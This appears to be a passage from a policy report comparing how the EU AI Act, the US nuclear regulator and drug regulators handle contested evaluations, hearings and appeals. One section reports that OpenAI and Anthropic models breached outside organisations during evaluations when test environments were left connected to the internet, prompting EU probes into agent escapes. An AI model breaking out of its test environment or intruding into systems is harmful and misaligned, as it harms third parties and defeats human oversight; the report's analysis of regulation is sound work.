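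These limits protect rivals whose documents are in the file. They matter most in disputes about how a model compares with others, where the decisive evidence may be a competitor's test results. They also keep the provider's engineers from seeing evidence that they understand best. An outside expert might notice an odd line in an unredacted prompt log but be unable to ask the engineers whether it would help their model. The expert can request a version that the engineers may read, but only within a week of getting access, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

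Nobody on the provider's side has a right to see the Commission's internal documents. The regulation does not define that term, so the Commission could argue that it covers its staff's notes on trial runs. The Commission can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. In competition cases, a 2005 Commission notice gives companies access to the results of studies the Commission orders, and to their terms of reference and method. By that standard, a provider should be able to see how an outside evaluator ran the test.

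### The decision and other orders

After the reply, the Commission either closes the case or issues a decision, which can include a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, and the provider has no right to question the evaluators. The provider can put questions in its reply. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, but they need not answer each question.

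The 21 days to respond and the access to the file apply only to fines. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. Article 94 (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, 2024) applies the procedure in the EU's product safety rules to these requests. Those rules normally give a company 10 working days to respond, and less in an emergency. A provider could therefore have less time to contest a request to withdraw its model than to contest a fine. It could refuse to withdraw the model and make its case later, but the Commission can fine it for refusing.

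This gap may matter a good deal in practice. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year (quoted in Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

### Oral hearings in competition cases

The Commission also investigates and decides EU competition cases, but in those cases a company can ask for an oral hearing after replying in writing. A hearing officer from outside the investigating team chairs the hearing and settles disputes about access to the file. The company's experts present their analysis to the officials on the case and to national competition authorities, and the hearing officer may let the participants question each other.

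This is still far from formal adjudication. The hearing is private, nobody testifies under oath, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that companies have no right to cross-examine witnesses. The hearing officer does not decide the case, and the commissioners who do are not normally there. But a hearing would let the provider's experts ask an evaluator "For all 60 trials?" in front of officials who had not written the findings.

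BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent official to oversee the procedure. It argued that written submissions may not be enough for disputes about how developers build and train a model and assess its risks. The Commission instead followed two newer EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online platforms and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for the largest technology companies. Both rely on written replies and guarantee only 14 days to submit them.

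Written cases under these laws can move quickly. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a case about how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants and share its search data. The Commission opened it in January 2026, published preliminary findings and invited comments from third parties in April, and adopted its decisions in July. Google then went to court. Competition cases often take years, but the written procedure does not explain all of the difference. The DMA also sets a six-month target for this kind of decision, and the Commission did not have to prove an infringement.

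### Contesting a systemic-risk classification

The AI Act's strictest duties, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, apply only to models that it classes as posing such risks. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider can submit arguments that its model is an exception. It has the burden of proof, and if it fails to convince the Commission, the classification stands.

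The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has detailed new reasons. The regulation on fines and evaluations does not cover either route, so a provider that contests its classification has no guaranteed 21 days or tiered access to the file. It has only its general right under EU law to be heard and to get reasons.

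A recent ruling suggests how the courts would treat such a dispute. The DSA imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Technius, which runs the adult site Stripchat, reported about 31 million users, while the Commission calculated about 62 million. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the figures differed because Technius had subtracted the 49% of its visitors who left after viewing a single page, while the Commission thought the starting figure already excluded such visits.

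On 14 October 2026, the General Court, which is the first to hear most challenges to Commission decisions, ruled for the Commission. No official method for counting users existed, but the court held that the Commission could reject Technius's method if it gave sufficient reasons. Technius had later recalculated its user count as 37 million, still below the threshold, but the court judged the decision only on the data available when the Commission made it. The court also ruled that 10 working days were enough for a reply, because Technius should already have had the data.

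A developer that argues its model is less capable than its training suggests would probably be treated the same way. It would need strong evaluations ready when it notifies the Commission, since better ones run a year later would not undo the original classification. However, Technius can still appeal on points of law, and counting visitors is simpler than measuring what a model can do.

### How closely EU courts review technical findings

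EU judges do not replace the Commission's technical assessments with their own, but they check more than whether an expert could hold the Commission's view. In Commission v Tetra Laval (2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it can support the conclusion.

A 1991 Court of Justice ruling shows how procedural safeguards can apply to disputes over technical comparisons. A Munich university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which depended on whether a European company made an equivalent one. The Commission consulted a group of experts and refused the exemption. The court declared the decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary knowledge, the university had no chance to be heard, and the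 Commission did not explain its decision adequately. It reasoned that procedural safeguards matter even more when officials have discretion over technical questions.

In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's energy labelling rules for vacuum cleaners after a challenge from the manufacturer Dyson. The rules relied on tests with an empty dust container, although the underlying law required labels to reflect energy use in actual operation. An AI provider could make a similar argument if a statute specified realistic test conditions and the testers ignored them. The AI Act mostly leaves such choices open, so the Commission would have more freedom to prefer its own tools.

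Judges can examine the evidence more closely, but this takes time. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers. Its case included a calculation to test whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the rebates without making a loss. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014 without examining the calculation, and the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. In 2022 the General Court found errors in the calculation and annulled the fine, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in 2024. Intel's win came 15 years after the Commission's decision, and few AI models stay on the market for even 18 months.

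Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the EU, which includes the General Court, unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. This power covers only the fine, and judges apply the kind of review in Tetra Laval to the finding of an infringement. They can also hold hearings, question witnesses and appoint experts. In a 1993 case about wood pulp prices, the Court of Justice annulled most of the Commission's decision after commissioning experts to analyse the market. Judges seldom appoint experts, so a provider could not count on this.

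### Comments on the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments until April. The Actuarial Association of Europe thought the framework was well structured (*Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation*, 2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked for more protection for providers, and Uuk asked for more openness towards the public. The Commission accepted some of these requests.

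| Issue | Draft | Requested change | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of reply | 50 pages | CCIA Europe: exceptions for complex cases | 50 pages |
| Oral hearing | None | BSA: a hearing on request | None |
| Logging of the tests | Commission can have it disabled and removed | BSA and CCIA Europe: drop this power | Commission can have it disabled |
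| Objecting to an outside expert | No procedure | CCIA Europe: a formal objection | Written observations |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only for significant new evidence | By decision, on grounds that remain open-ended |
| Published findings and evidence from outsiders | Neither | Uuk: both | Neither |

The extra week is useful, but providers still get less than the four weeks that companies normally have in competition cases. The Commission conceded mostly on details and kept the basic design, which it is now applying more widely. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, the Commission proposed similar rules in October for cases about AI systems that it supervises directly, such as those in large online platforms, and there too only outside advisers would see the full file.

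### The case for and against deciding on paper

The best argument for the EU's procedure is that many disputes over AI evaluations are about measurement, and the experiments with rival experts suggest that a written exchange can handle such disputes. A provider that thinks the Commission set too generous a time limit can rerun the test with a shorter one and attach the logs. Deciding without a hearing also saves time, which matters for short-lived models.

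Written procedure could also help outsiders, because a small research group can write a 10-page critique but can't afford a legal team. The EU has made little use of this. Help Net Security noted that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have a separate channel. If the Commission opens a case because one of them complained, it must hear that company before closing the case. No other outsider has a right to comment, although the Commission could invite comments, as it did in the Google case. Uuk pointed out that even downstream providers may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on, and that the draft did not expressly keep their identity confidential. The final text does not either.

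A written procedure works poorly when the evaluators left no record of something they did, such as an informal trial of the hinted prompt. The provider can only ask about it in writing, and the officials who reply will probably be colleagues of the people who ran the test. The same institution commissions the test, makes the accusation, reads the defence and sets the fine. Even honest officials who have spent months on a case may struggle to see that a central assumption was wrong.

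The usual defence of letting one authority both investigate and fine a company is that courts can correct its decisions. In Menarini v Italy (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this arrangement if a court can review the whole decision. Court review answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because it can be slow, as Intel's 15-year court challenge shows. A simpler remedy would be to give someone outside the case team, such as a hearing officer, the power to make evaluators answer specific written questions.

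### The first cases

The AI Office has not yet tested this procedure on a disputed evaluation. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

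The cases closest to a formal proceeding concern tests that went wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

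On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December.

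The first dispute would probably be legal. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers accidents during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

If the Commission wins that argument, it may also have to establish what the companies knew about the flaws in their test environments. California, which is suing OpenAI over the same break-in, can question the company's employees under oath. The Commission would have to rely mainly on the companies' documents and written answers, although it can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers.

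## How the US nuclear regulator moved from trials to timed hearings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with full trials, whereas the European Commission kept oral hearings out of its procedure for AI models. Since 1982 the NRC has replaced much of its trial procedure with written evidence and questions from the judge, and in 2026 it added fixed deadlines. Its disputes often resemble disputes over AI evaluations because they concern computer models, safety margins and predictions. But the objector in a nuclear licensing case is usually a neighbour, an environmental group or a state, and the company is defending an application that the NRC's staff expects to approve.

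### Why reactors got trials

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask for a hearing. The Act does not specify the form of the hearing, and it lacks the words "on the record", which would clearly trigger the formal hearing requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Atomic Energy Commission, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced in 1975, chose trial-style hearings anyway, partly to show that it could be objective about an industry it was also promoting.

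The regulator's objectivity was soon in doubt. In 1956 it approved construction of the Fermi reactor, near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had written that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring a hearing on every power reactor, even if nobody objected. Lawyers still call these "mandatory hearings", as opposed to contested hearings, in which someone disputes the application.

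In a contested case, the parties could demand each other's documents, send written questions and interview witnesses under oath before the hearing. Their lawyers then cross-examined the witnesses in front of a licensing board. Some cases lasted up to seven years.

It is hard to say how much of that time was due to the trial procedure. At Seabrook, the New Hampshire plant in the 1978 court case about hot water, the owners finished the first reactor in 1986 but did not get a full-power licence until 1990. The main dispute was about how to evacuate the nearby beaches. Massachusetts had refused to take part in the planning, and a ban on cross-examination would not have changed that.

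### Informal hearings and stricter contentions

The NRC first gave up trials for materials licences, which cover hospitals, laboratories, uranium processors and other users of radioactive substances. In 1982 it decided that a dispute over Kerr-McGee's plan to demolish buildings and store contaminated soil at a thorium site in West Chicago, Illinois, needed only an informal hearing. The city sued for a formal hearing and lost in 1983. The ruling established a presumption against requiring formal hearings where a statute is unclear.

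The NRC turned this practice into a general rule in 1989. A single presiding officer decided each materials case mainly from written submissions and a file of documents that the staff compiled. The officer could ask the parties questions and hold an oral session if the written record was not enough. The parties had no right to cross-examine.

Another rule from 1989 probably had a greater effect on objectors to reactors. It required each contention to include supporting facts or expert opinion, and enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant about something that mattered to the decision. Objectors now had to find much of their evidence before they had any right to the other side's documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued because it thought the rule would keep important issues out of hearings, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1990.

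The NRC acknowledged in 2004 that the informal hearings had met some of its goals but that parts of the procedure had continued to prolong cases. The bulky written records that Cyr had criticised in 2000 were probably one reason.

### The procedure of 2004

In January 2004 the NRC extended a modified version of the informal procedure to most reactor licensing. An ordinary contested case went as follows:

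1. Anyone who wanted a hearing had 60 days from the public notice to file a request, along with every contention.
2. A licensing board decided which contentions met the 1989 standard and dismissed the rest.
3. Within 30 days of the board's order, the parties had to hand over their relevant documents and name their experts without waiting for a request. They had to keep these disclosures up to date. This replaced most of the old demands for documents and pre-hearing interviews.
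4. The parties filed written testimony and then had 20 days to rebut each other's. They also sent the board questions that they wanted it to ask.
5. The board held an oral hearing and questioned the witnesses itself. If all the parties agreed, it could decide on documents alone.
6. A party that wanted to cross-examine a witness had to ask for permission and file a plan. The plan listed the issues, the aim of the questioning and the proposed line of questions, and the board kept it confidential until the decision. The board could grant permission only if it found cross-examination necessary for an adequate record.

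The NRC kept full trial procedure for reactor licensing disputes about a past event when an eyewitness's credibility was likely to be at issue or the outcome depended on someone's motive or intent. It also kept trials for most enforcement cases, in which the agency penalises a company or orders it to do something, and for the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

Written testimony was still sworn. Under eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, a person who signs an affidavit declares under penalty of perjury that it is true and correct to the best of their knowledge. A regulator can therefore penalize lying without holding a trial. Such penalties helped a great deal in the experiments with dishonest experts.

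In the earlier example, a tester added a hint to the prompt after 30 of 60 trials. Under the 2004 procedure, the developer would probably find the changed prompt in the disclosed logs and could ask the board to question the tester about it. If the logs were incomplete, the developer could submit a plan for cross-examination about informal trials of the hint. A full trial would be available only if someone's truthfulness was in dispute, for instance if the tester denied changing the prompt but a colleague remembered her doing it.

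A party therefore has to show that an eyewitness's honesty is in question before it gets the procedure best suited to testing it. An objector may not know enough to show this, particularly if the relevant events happened inside the regulator.

### Citizens Awareness Network v. United States

The Citizens Awareness Network, a New England group critical of nuclear power, challenged the 2004 rule in the First Circuit. The cover of its brief, Citizens Awareness Network (2004), lists the National Whistleblower Center and a committee concerned with the Zion nuclear plant as supporters, and the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute on the NRC's side. The objectors argued that the rule broke the APA by removing discovery, the right to demand evidence before a hearing, and by restricting cross-examination.

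In December 2004 the court upheld the rule. It did not decide whether the Atomic Energy Act requires formal adjudication, because it found that the new hearings met the APA's formal standards. The APA does not guarantee discovery. The NRC allowed cross-examination only when it was needed for an adequate record, and it assured the judges that this test was equivalent to the APA's.

The court approved the rule but warned that if the NRC applied it less generously than promised, the court's opinion would not protect the rule from another challenge. A licensing board that routinely refused cross-examination in cases that needed it would therefore expose the agency to a lawsuit, but the objector could sue only after losing.

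Under the ruling, even a statute that requires formal adjudication would probably let an AI regulator rely on sworn written testimony and questions from the judge, with cross-examination only by permission. Congress would have to write a stronger right to cross-examination into the law if it wanted developers to be able to question the government's testers in every case.

### Hearings were still long after 2004

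There appear to be no public figures on how long contested hearings took before and after 2004, how many contentions boards admitted, or how many the objectors won. Evidence from individual cases is mixed.

Louisiana Energy Services applied in 1991 to build a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. In 1997 a licensing board ruled against the application, partly because of the plant's possible effects on two mostly Black communities nearby, and the company withdrew the next year. In December 2003 it applied to build a similar plant in New Mexico and received a licence after about 30 months. The NRC had set a timetable for the second review at the start, but the new site also had more local support, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the timetable.

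The 2004 procedure could also be slow, as in the Indian Point case in New York. The plant's owner applied to renew its licences in 2007. The board held its main hearings in 2012 and ruled in 2013, and an appeal on one issue lasted until 2016. The state settled with the owner in 2017, and the regulator issued the renewed licences in 2018. The reactors kept running throughout, because an operator that applies for renewal in time can continue under its old licence. The delay therefore cost the company much less than it would have cost a developer whose model was offline.

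The process was slow partly because boards usually waited for the NRC staff to finish reviewing an application before holding a hearing on safety. The NRC (2005) adopted model schedules that presiding officers had to use as a starting point. Under one schedule, the hearing starts 175 days after the staff publishes its safety report and any environmental report, and the decision is due 90 days after the record closes. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal rules, still carried this schedule in August 2026. Even a hearing of a few days therefore adds about nine months to the review.

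### The rule of November 2026

Congress and the president then made this sequence hard to keep. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which aims to speed up the deployment of advanced reactors, directed the NRC towards faster licensing. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. According to the NRC, the order set deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a licence renewal. If the old model schedule took up nine of the 18 months, the staff would have nine months to review a new reactor.

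The NRC (2025) first rescinded a few of its rules on hearing management and formal adjudication. In March, the NRC (2026) proposed a much larger revision, with a target of 8 to 14 months for most adjudications. The final rule, published on 3 November, applies to contested proceedings announced on or after 3 December 2026. The National Law Review (2026) called it the most significant change to the NRC's hearing procedure since 2004.

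The rule sorts licensing cases into three tracks:

| Track | Typical cases | Expected time for the contested proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new commercial reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | Licence renewals, most licence amendments, and new copies of a reactor that is already operating | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Narrow changes, such as a small power increase that an operator justifies with more precise instruments | Under 6 months |

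These figures are separate from the staff's review of the application, which usually lasts 18 months in standard cases and 12 months in focused ones. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gave 18 and 12 months as limits on the hearings, but these match the review schedules in the National Law Review.

Running the hearing and the staff's review at the same time should save the most time. Once a board admits a contention, the hearing starts as soon as practicable while the staff continues its work. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, estimated that a hearing could begin within weeks and promised that it "will never be the long pole in the tent".

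The drawback is that the objector may have to argue its case before the regulator's own experts have finished. If the staff later finds a problem, the objector can file a new contention. But under the rule, each hearing notice must state a cut-off, after which a contention that raises a new issue has to meet the standard for reopening a closed record. The objector must generally show that the issue is significant and that the new evidence would probably have changed the result.

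Suppose an AI regulator copied this schedule. A developer contests a result of 18 successes in 60 trials while the testers run another 540. The extra trials arrive after the cut-off, and their logs contain the first evidence that some of the tasks were in the model's training data. The developer would then have to show that removing those tasks would probably change the outcome, which is harder than showing that contamination raises a genuine dispute. A regulator that wanted fast hearings could avoid this problem by finishing its tests before starting the schedule, because an AI evaluation usually takes far less time than a reactor review.

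The rule also sets deadlines for presiding officers' initial decisions and for their rulings on hearing requests and contentions. They must make those rulings on time unless extraordinary circumstances prevent it. In the rules in force in July, the general provision in the eCFR let a presiding officer extend most time limits for "good cause", a much easier standard to meet.

A party must now identify the legal requirement its contention relies on and state whether the contention alleges an omission or an inadequacy. A company can usually defeat a contention about an omission by supplying the missing material. In an AI case, "the report does not state the prompts" would allege an omission, which the regulator could fix in an afternoon by publishing them. "The prompts in trials 31 to 60 contained a hint" would allege an inadequacy in the test, and publishing the prompts would not resolve it.

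The NRC also reduced disclosure. Its staff no longer has to compile a separate hearing file, and parties do not have to hand over nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), written when the rule was still a proposal, explained that this was partly because much of the relevant information is already in the agency's electronic document library. This reasoning would not apply to AI, because no public library holds the prompts, logs and failed attempts from government evaluations. A tester might also have mentioned an informal trial in the kind of internal messages that the NRC now excludes.

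### What the NRC dropped

The proposal would have restricted representation by people who are not lawyers, and it would have made litigants argue the merits of their contentions before the board had decided whether to admit them. Both ideas would have been harder on objectors, and the NRC dropped them after public comments. A small citizens' group can therefore still send an engineer or a retired teacher to argue its case, and it does not have to pay for full expert testimony on a contention that the board may reject.

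The proposal also had five categories of case instead of three and would have allowed up to two evidentiary hearings on admitted contentions, according to Pillsbury, a law firm that represents licence applicants. The final rule did not raise the basic standard for admitting contentions or change who has standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the case to take part. The commissioners used to preside over licence transfer cases under a separate procedure. Those cases now go to a licensing board under the same informal rules as most others.

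### Hearings that nobody contests

The NRC changed mandatory hearings separately. These hearings have no opposing party, so the commissioners or a board question the applicant and the agency's own staff. A 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland told the agency to consider environmental effects independently, even when nobody raised them. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (NRC, 2026), a rule that took effect on 15 May, removed hearing requirements that the agency considered unnecessary under the Atomic Energy Act. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) reports that these included regulations calling for specific environmental findings.

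The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) set out the agency's new approach in June. The NRC explained in its announcement that mandatory hearings had often come near the end of a review, after the staff had done most of the technical work. The new process moves public participation earlier and uses simpler procedures. The Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that three members of the House had introduced the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, which would abolish hearings on uncontested applications.

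Abolishing hearings at which nobody disagrees seems unlikely to make decisions much less accurate. In the debate experiments, people did little better, and sometimes worse, when they could question a single adviser. An early public meeting may be more useful than a late hearing, since a resident who knows about a flooding problem can mention it while the engineers can still change the design. But a mandatory hearing also makes officials explain an approval in public, which a regulator that approved an AI model without opposition might otherwise never have to do.

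### Industry, objectors and states

Industry lawyers mostly welcomed the changes. Pillsbury applauded the NRC's efforts in its comments on the proposal. Orrick thought the proposed limits on discovery might lower the overall cost of litigation but require more effort early on. Morgan Lewis, summarizing the final rule in *Up & Atom*, also expected more work at the start of a case, in return for shorter and more predictable proceedings.

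The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, wanted to keep public challenges but filter them strictly. Its *NIA Public Comments* asked the NRC to tell its boards to exclude late contentions that are immaterial or "would not significantly improve the license review". The aim is sensible, but a board has to guess how useful an argument will be before hearing the evidence.

Admission has mattered even more to objectors since the Supreme Court decided NRC v. Texas in June 2025. The NRC had licensed a private store for nuclear waste in Texas. Some opponents had tried to join the licensing case and failed, while others had only sent comments and letters. The Court held by six votes to three that only those the NRC has admitted as parties can challenge a final licence in court, as Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) explained.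 A group that the NRC turns away can ask a court to review the refusal but cannot contest the licence itself.

States have an easier route into hearings. A state that hosts a facility does not have to prove standing, and it can take part as an interested government without filing a contention of its own. Texas did not use this route and so lost its chance to be heard in court. New York used its rights fully at Indian Point, where it had the money to hire experts and pursue a technical dispute for years.

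An AI statute could follow the NRC in admitting only specific, supported objections. Outside groups would then need some access to test results before the filing deadline. Otherwise the rule would exclude objectors for lacking evidence the regulator had withheld, and under a court-review provision like the NRC's, they could not challenge the decision later.

### Whether the decisions were right

The accuracy of the NRC's hearings is hard to measure because serious accidents are so rare that a plant can run safely for decades after a badly reasoned decision. The best available evidence comes from cases in which a hearing exposed a weak assumption or failed to expose one.

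In 1997 a group of power companies called Private Fuel Storage applied to store spent nuclear fuel in Utah, in a valley where about 7,000 military F-16 flights passed each year. The NRC required the chance of a crash into the site to be below one in a million per year. The companies cut their estimate of the crash rate by 85.5%, because they assumed the pilot could steer away from the site in that share of crashes. Without that cut, the estimate would be almost seven times as high.

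Utah contested the assumption, and both sides called former Air Force officers as witnesses under full trial procedure. In 2003 the licensing board rejected the adjustment and put the risk at more than four in a million. The correction was important because it moved the project across a numerical threshold. How much cross-examination contributed is unclear, because the experts had also studied accident reports, which they could have debated in writing.

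Questioning had discredited one estimate, but the parties needed a new analysis to replace it. After the correction, the board still had to decide whether the site was safe. It heard evidence about whether a crashing jet would break open the storage casks, and in 2005 it found by two votes to one that the risk of a radiation release was low enough. The companies received their licence in 2006, almost nine years after they applied, but never built the facility.

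At Indian Point, the disputed numbers were inputs to a computer model that compared the costs and benefits of safety upgrades. New York argued that the model assumed an unrealistically quick and cheap clean-up after a severe accident. The licensing board held a hearing under the 2004 procedure, with judges leading the questioning, and sided with the plant's owner and the NRC staff. In 2016 the commissioners reviewed the case on paper, decided that the inputs lacked adequate support, and told the staff to rerun the analysis with different values. One case is not enough to tell whether cross-examination would have persuaded the board.

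In a 2012 case, by contrast, the objectors did not need to cross-examine anyone because the facts were simple. A licensing board found that the company planning a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs was ineligible for a licence because the French utility EDF owned all of it, and federal law restricts foreign ownership. Nobody disputed who owned the company. In April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, the NRC issued a rule exempting members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, including France, from its ownership restriction.

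These cases suggest that three things matter more than which side asks the questions: access to the assumptions behind a calculation, an opponent with enough expertise to challenge them, and an independent person to decide. In 2026 the NRC kept independent legal and technical judges but gave them less time. Whether they will miss more errors is unknown, because no cases have begun under the new rule. An AI regulator could check for missed errors more cheaply than the NRC by taking a sample of decided cases and rerunning the disputed evaluations with more trials and better tools.

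The NRC's timed tracks would not cover the dispute an AI developer is most likely to have. They apply to challenges to pending applications, and the rule excludes enforcement cases and cases about denied applications. A company contesting an order to stop operating is in an enforcement case, and in 2004 the NRC kept trial procedure as the default for those cases. A developer facing the suspension of a licensed model could therefore cite nuclear practice to argue for a trial, while an outside group objecting to the same model's licence would get the shorter hearing.

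## How drug and chemical regulators changed their hearings

Nuclear licensing hearings mostly concern plants that a company wants to build or keep running. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EPA often face disputes more like the one over Fable 5, in which a product is already on sale, officials think the evidence counts against it, and the maker disagrees. Both agencies once relied on long hearings with cross-examination but have since cut them back. Three drugs that the FDA withdrew over their makers' objections show how its procedure changed.

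### Baytril: a formal hearing

In October 1996 the FDA approved Bayer's antibiotic Baytril (enrofloxacin) for chickens and turkeys. Doctors use closely related fluoroquinolones to treat serious food poisoning. On 31 October 2000 the FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine proposed to withdraw the approval. It argued that the drug led to resistant *Campylobacter* bacteria in poultry, that the bacteria passed to people, and that the resulting infections were a hazard to human health.

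The burden of proof favoured the centre, which only had to raise serious questions about the drug's safety. Bayer then had to show that the drug was safe, so it would lose if the epidemiology was inconclusive.

The FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner* records how long each stage took. Bayer asked for a hearing in November 2000, and the agency took almost 15 months to grant it. The parties filed their direct testimony in writing in December 2002. Their lawyers cross-examined eight witnesses between 28 April and 7 May 2003. An administrative law judge ruled against Bayer in March 2004. Bayer and a trade association filed 234 pages of objections, which the commissioner rejected on 27 July 2005. According to the FDA's *Withdrawal of Enrofloxacin for Poultry*, the order took effect on 12 September, almost five years after the proposal.

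Cross-examination took up only 10 days of that time. Bayer spent most of it waiting for officials to grant the hearing, for the judge to write his decision and for the commissioner to review it. Abolishing cross-examination alone would have saved very little time.

The questioning did discredit one witness, Bayer's expert on risk analysis. He admitted that his quotation of a research article would not have met a journal's standards. He also said he had put quotation marks around a description of the centre's risk assessment because he was "pretty sure" it was the centre's phrase. The judge found that the expert had intentionally misquoted published articles, and excluded his testimony. The commissioner agreed, although he read the testimony in case a court reviewed the decision.

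Anyone could have found the errors without a hearing by comparing the quotations with the originals. Cross-examination added the witness's own explanation, which made it much harder to treat the errors as accidental. The cross-examination probably did not decide the case, because the commissioner relied on many published studies that did not depend on this witness.

The hearing also did not cover arguments that many people would consider important. The judge excluded evidence about the drug's economic benefits and the environmental effects of withdrawing it. The commissioner thought the judge should have excluded evidence of human health benefits as well, because the statute's only test was whether the drug was safe. The Animal Health Institute, the trade association that had joined Bayer, complained that the loss of the drug would increase animal suffering and death (AHI (2005)). Under an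 AI law with the same test, a developer could not defend a model by showing that it helps security teams more than it helps criminals.

### Makena: a public hearing with outside advisers

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in 2011 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to be sold on early evidence if the maker runs another trial to confirm the benefit. In the first trial, of 463 women, about 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. In the confirmatory trial, which had about 1,700 participants and reported in 2019, about 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies in the drug group were no healthier than those in the placebo group.

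The two trials had tested different populations, much as the developer and the regulator in the worked example had used different tools. Most of the women in the second trial lived outside the United States and were at lower risk of an early birth. The drug's owner argued that it might still help women at higher risk. The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which regulates human medicines, looked for a group that the drug helped, did not find one, and proposed to withdraw the drug in October 2020.

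The owner, by then Covis Pharma, got its hearing two years later, over three days in October 2022. A senior official from another part of the FDA presided. The centre, Covis and members of the public gave presentations and answered questions, and then a committee of outside advisers discussed the case and voted. Under the FDA's rules for these hearings, the advisers and up to three representatives from each side could question any speaker. Experts could therefore question each other directly, without sworn testimony or an administrative law judge.

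The advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. They also voted 13 to 1 that Makena did not reduce the risk of preterm birth in women who had already had one. In 2019, a committee had voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The hearing may have persuaded some people, but the committee's members had also changed, and there was new evidence from combining the results of many trials of similar treatments.

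Covis could submit a further brief on the presiding officer's report before the final decision. On 6 April 2023, about 30 months after the proposal, the FDA's commissioner and its chief scientist withdrew the approval. BioPharma Dive reported that they refused Covis's request to delay the effective date. Fortune (2023) described this as the first time the agency had forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, though in 2011 the FDA had revoked one use of the cancer drug Avastin after a similar hearing.

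### Pepaxto: a written appeal

In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which replaced the hearing on withdrawing a drug's accelerated approval with a new procedure. The FDA must explain why it proposes to withdraw approval, offer the company a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and consider a written appeal. It must also take public comments and publish a response to them. If the company asks, the FDA must consult an advisory committee, unless one has already met on the issue.

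The agency first used this procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Pepaxto had received accelerated approval in 2021 because it shrank tumours in about a quarter of patients. In the confirmatory trial, patients who took it lived a median of about 20 months, compared with 25 months for patients on an existing drug. The maker, Oncopeptides, argued that some groups of patients did better than others.

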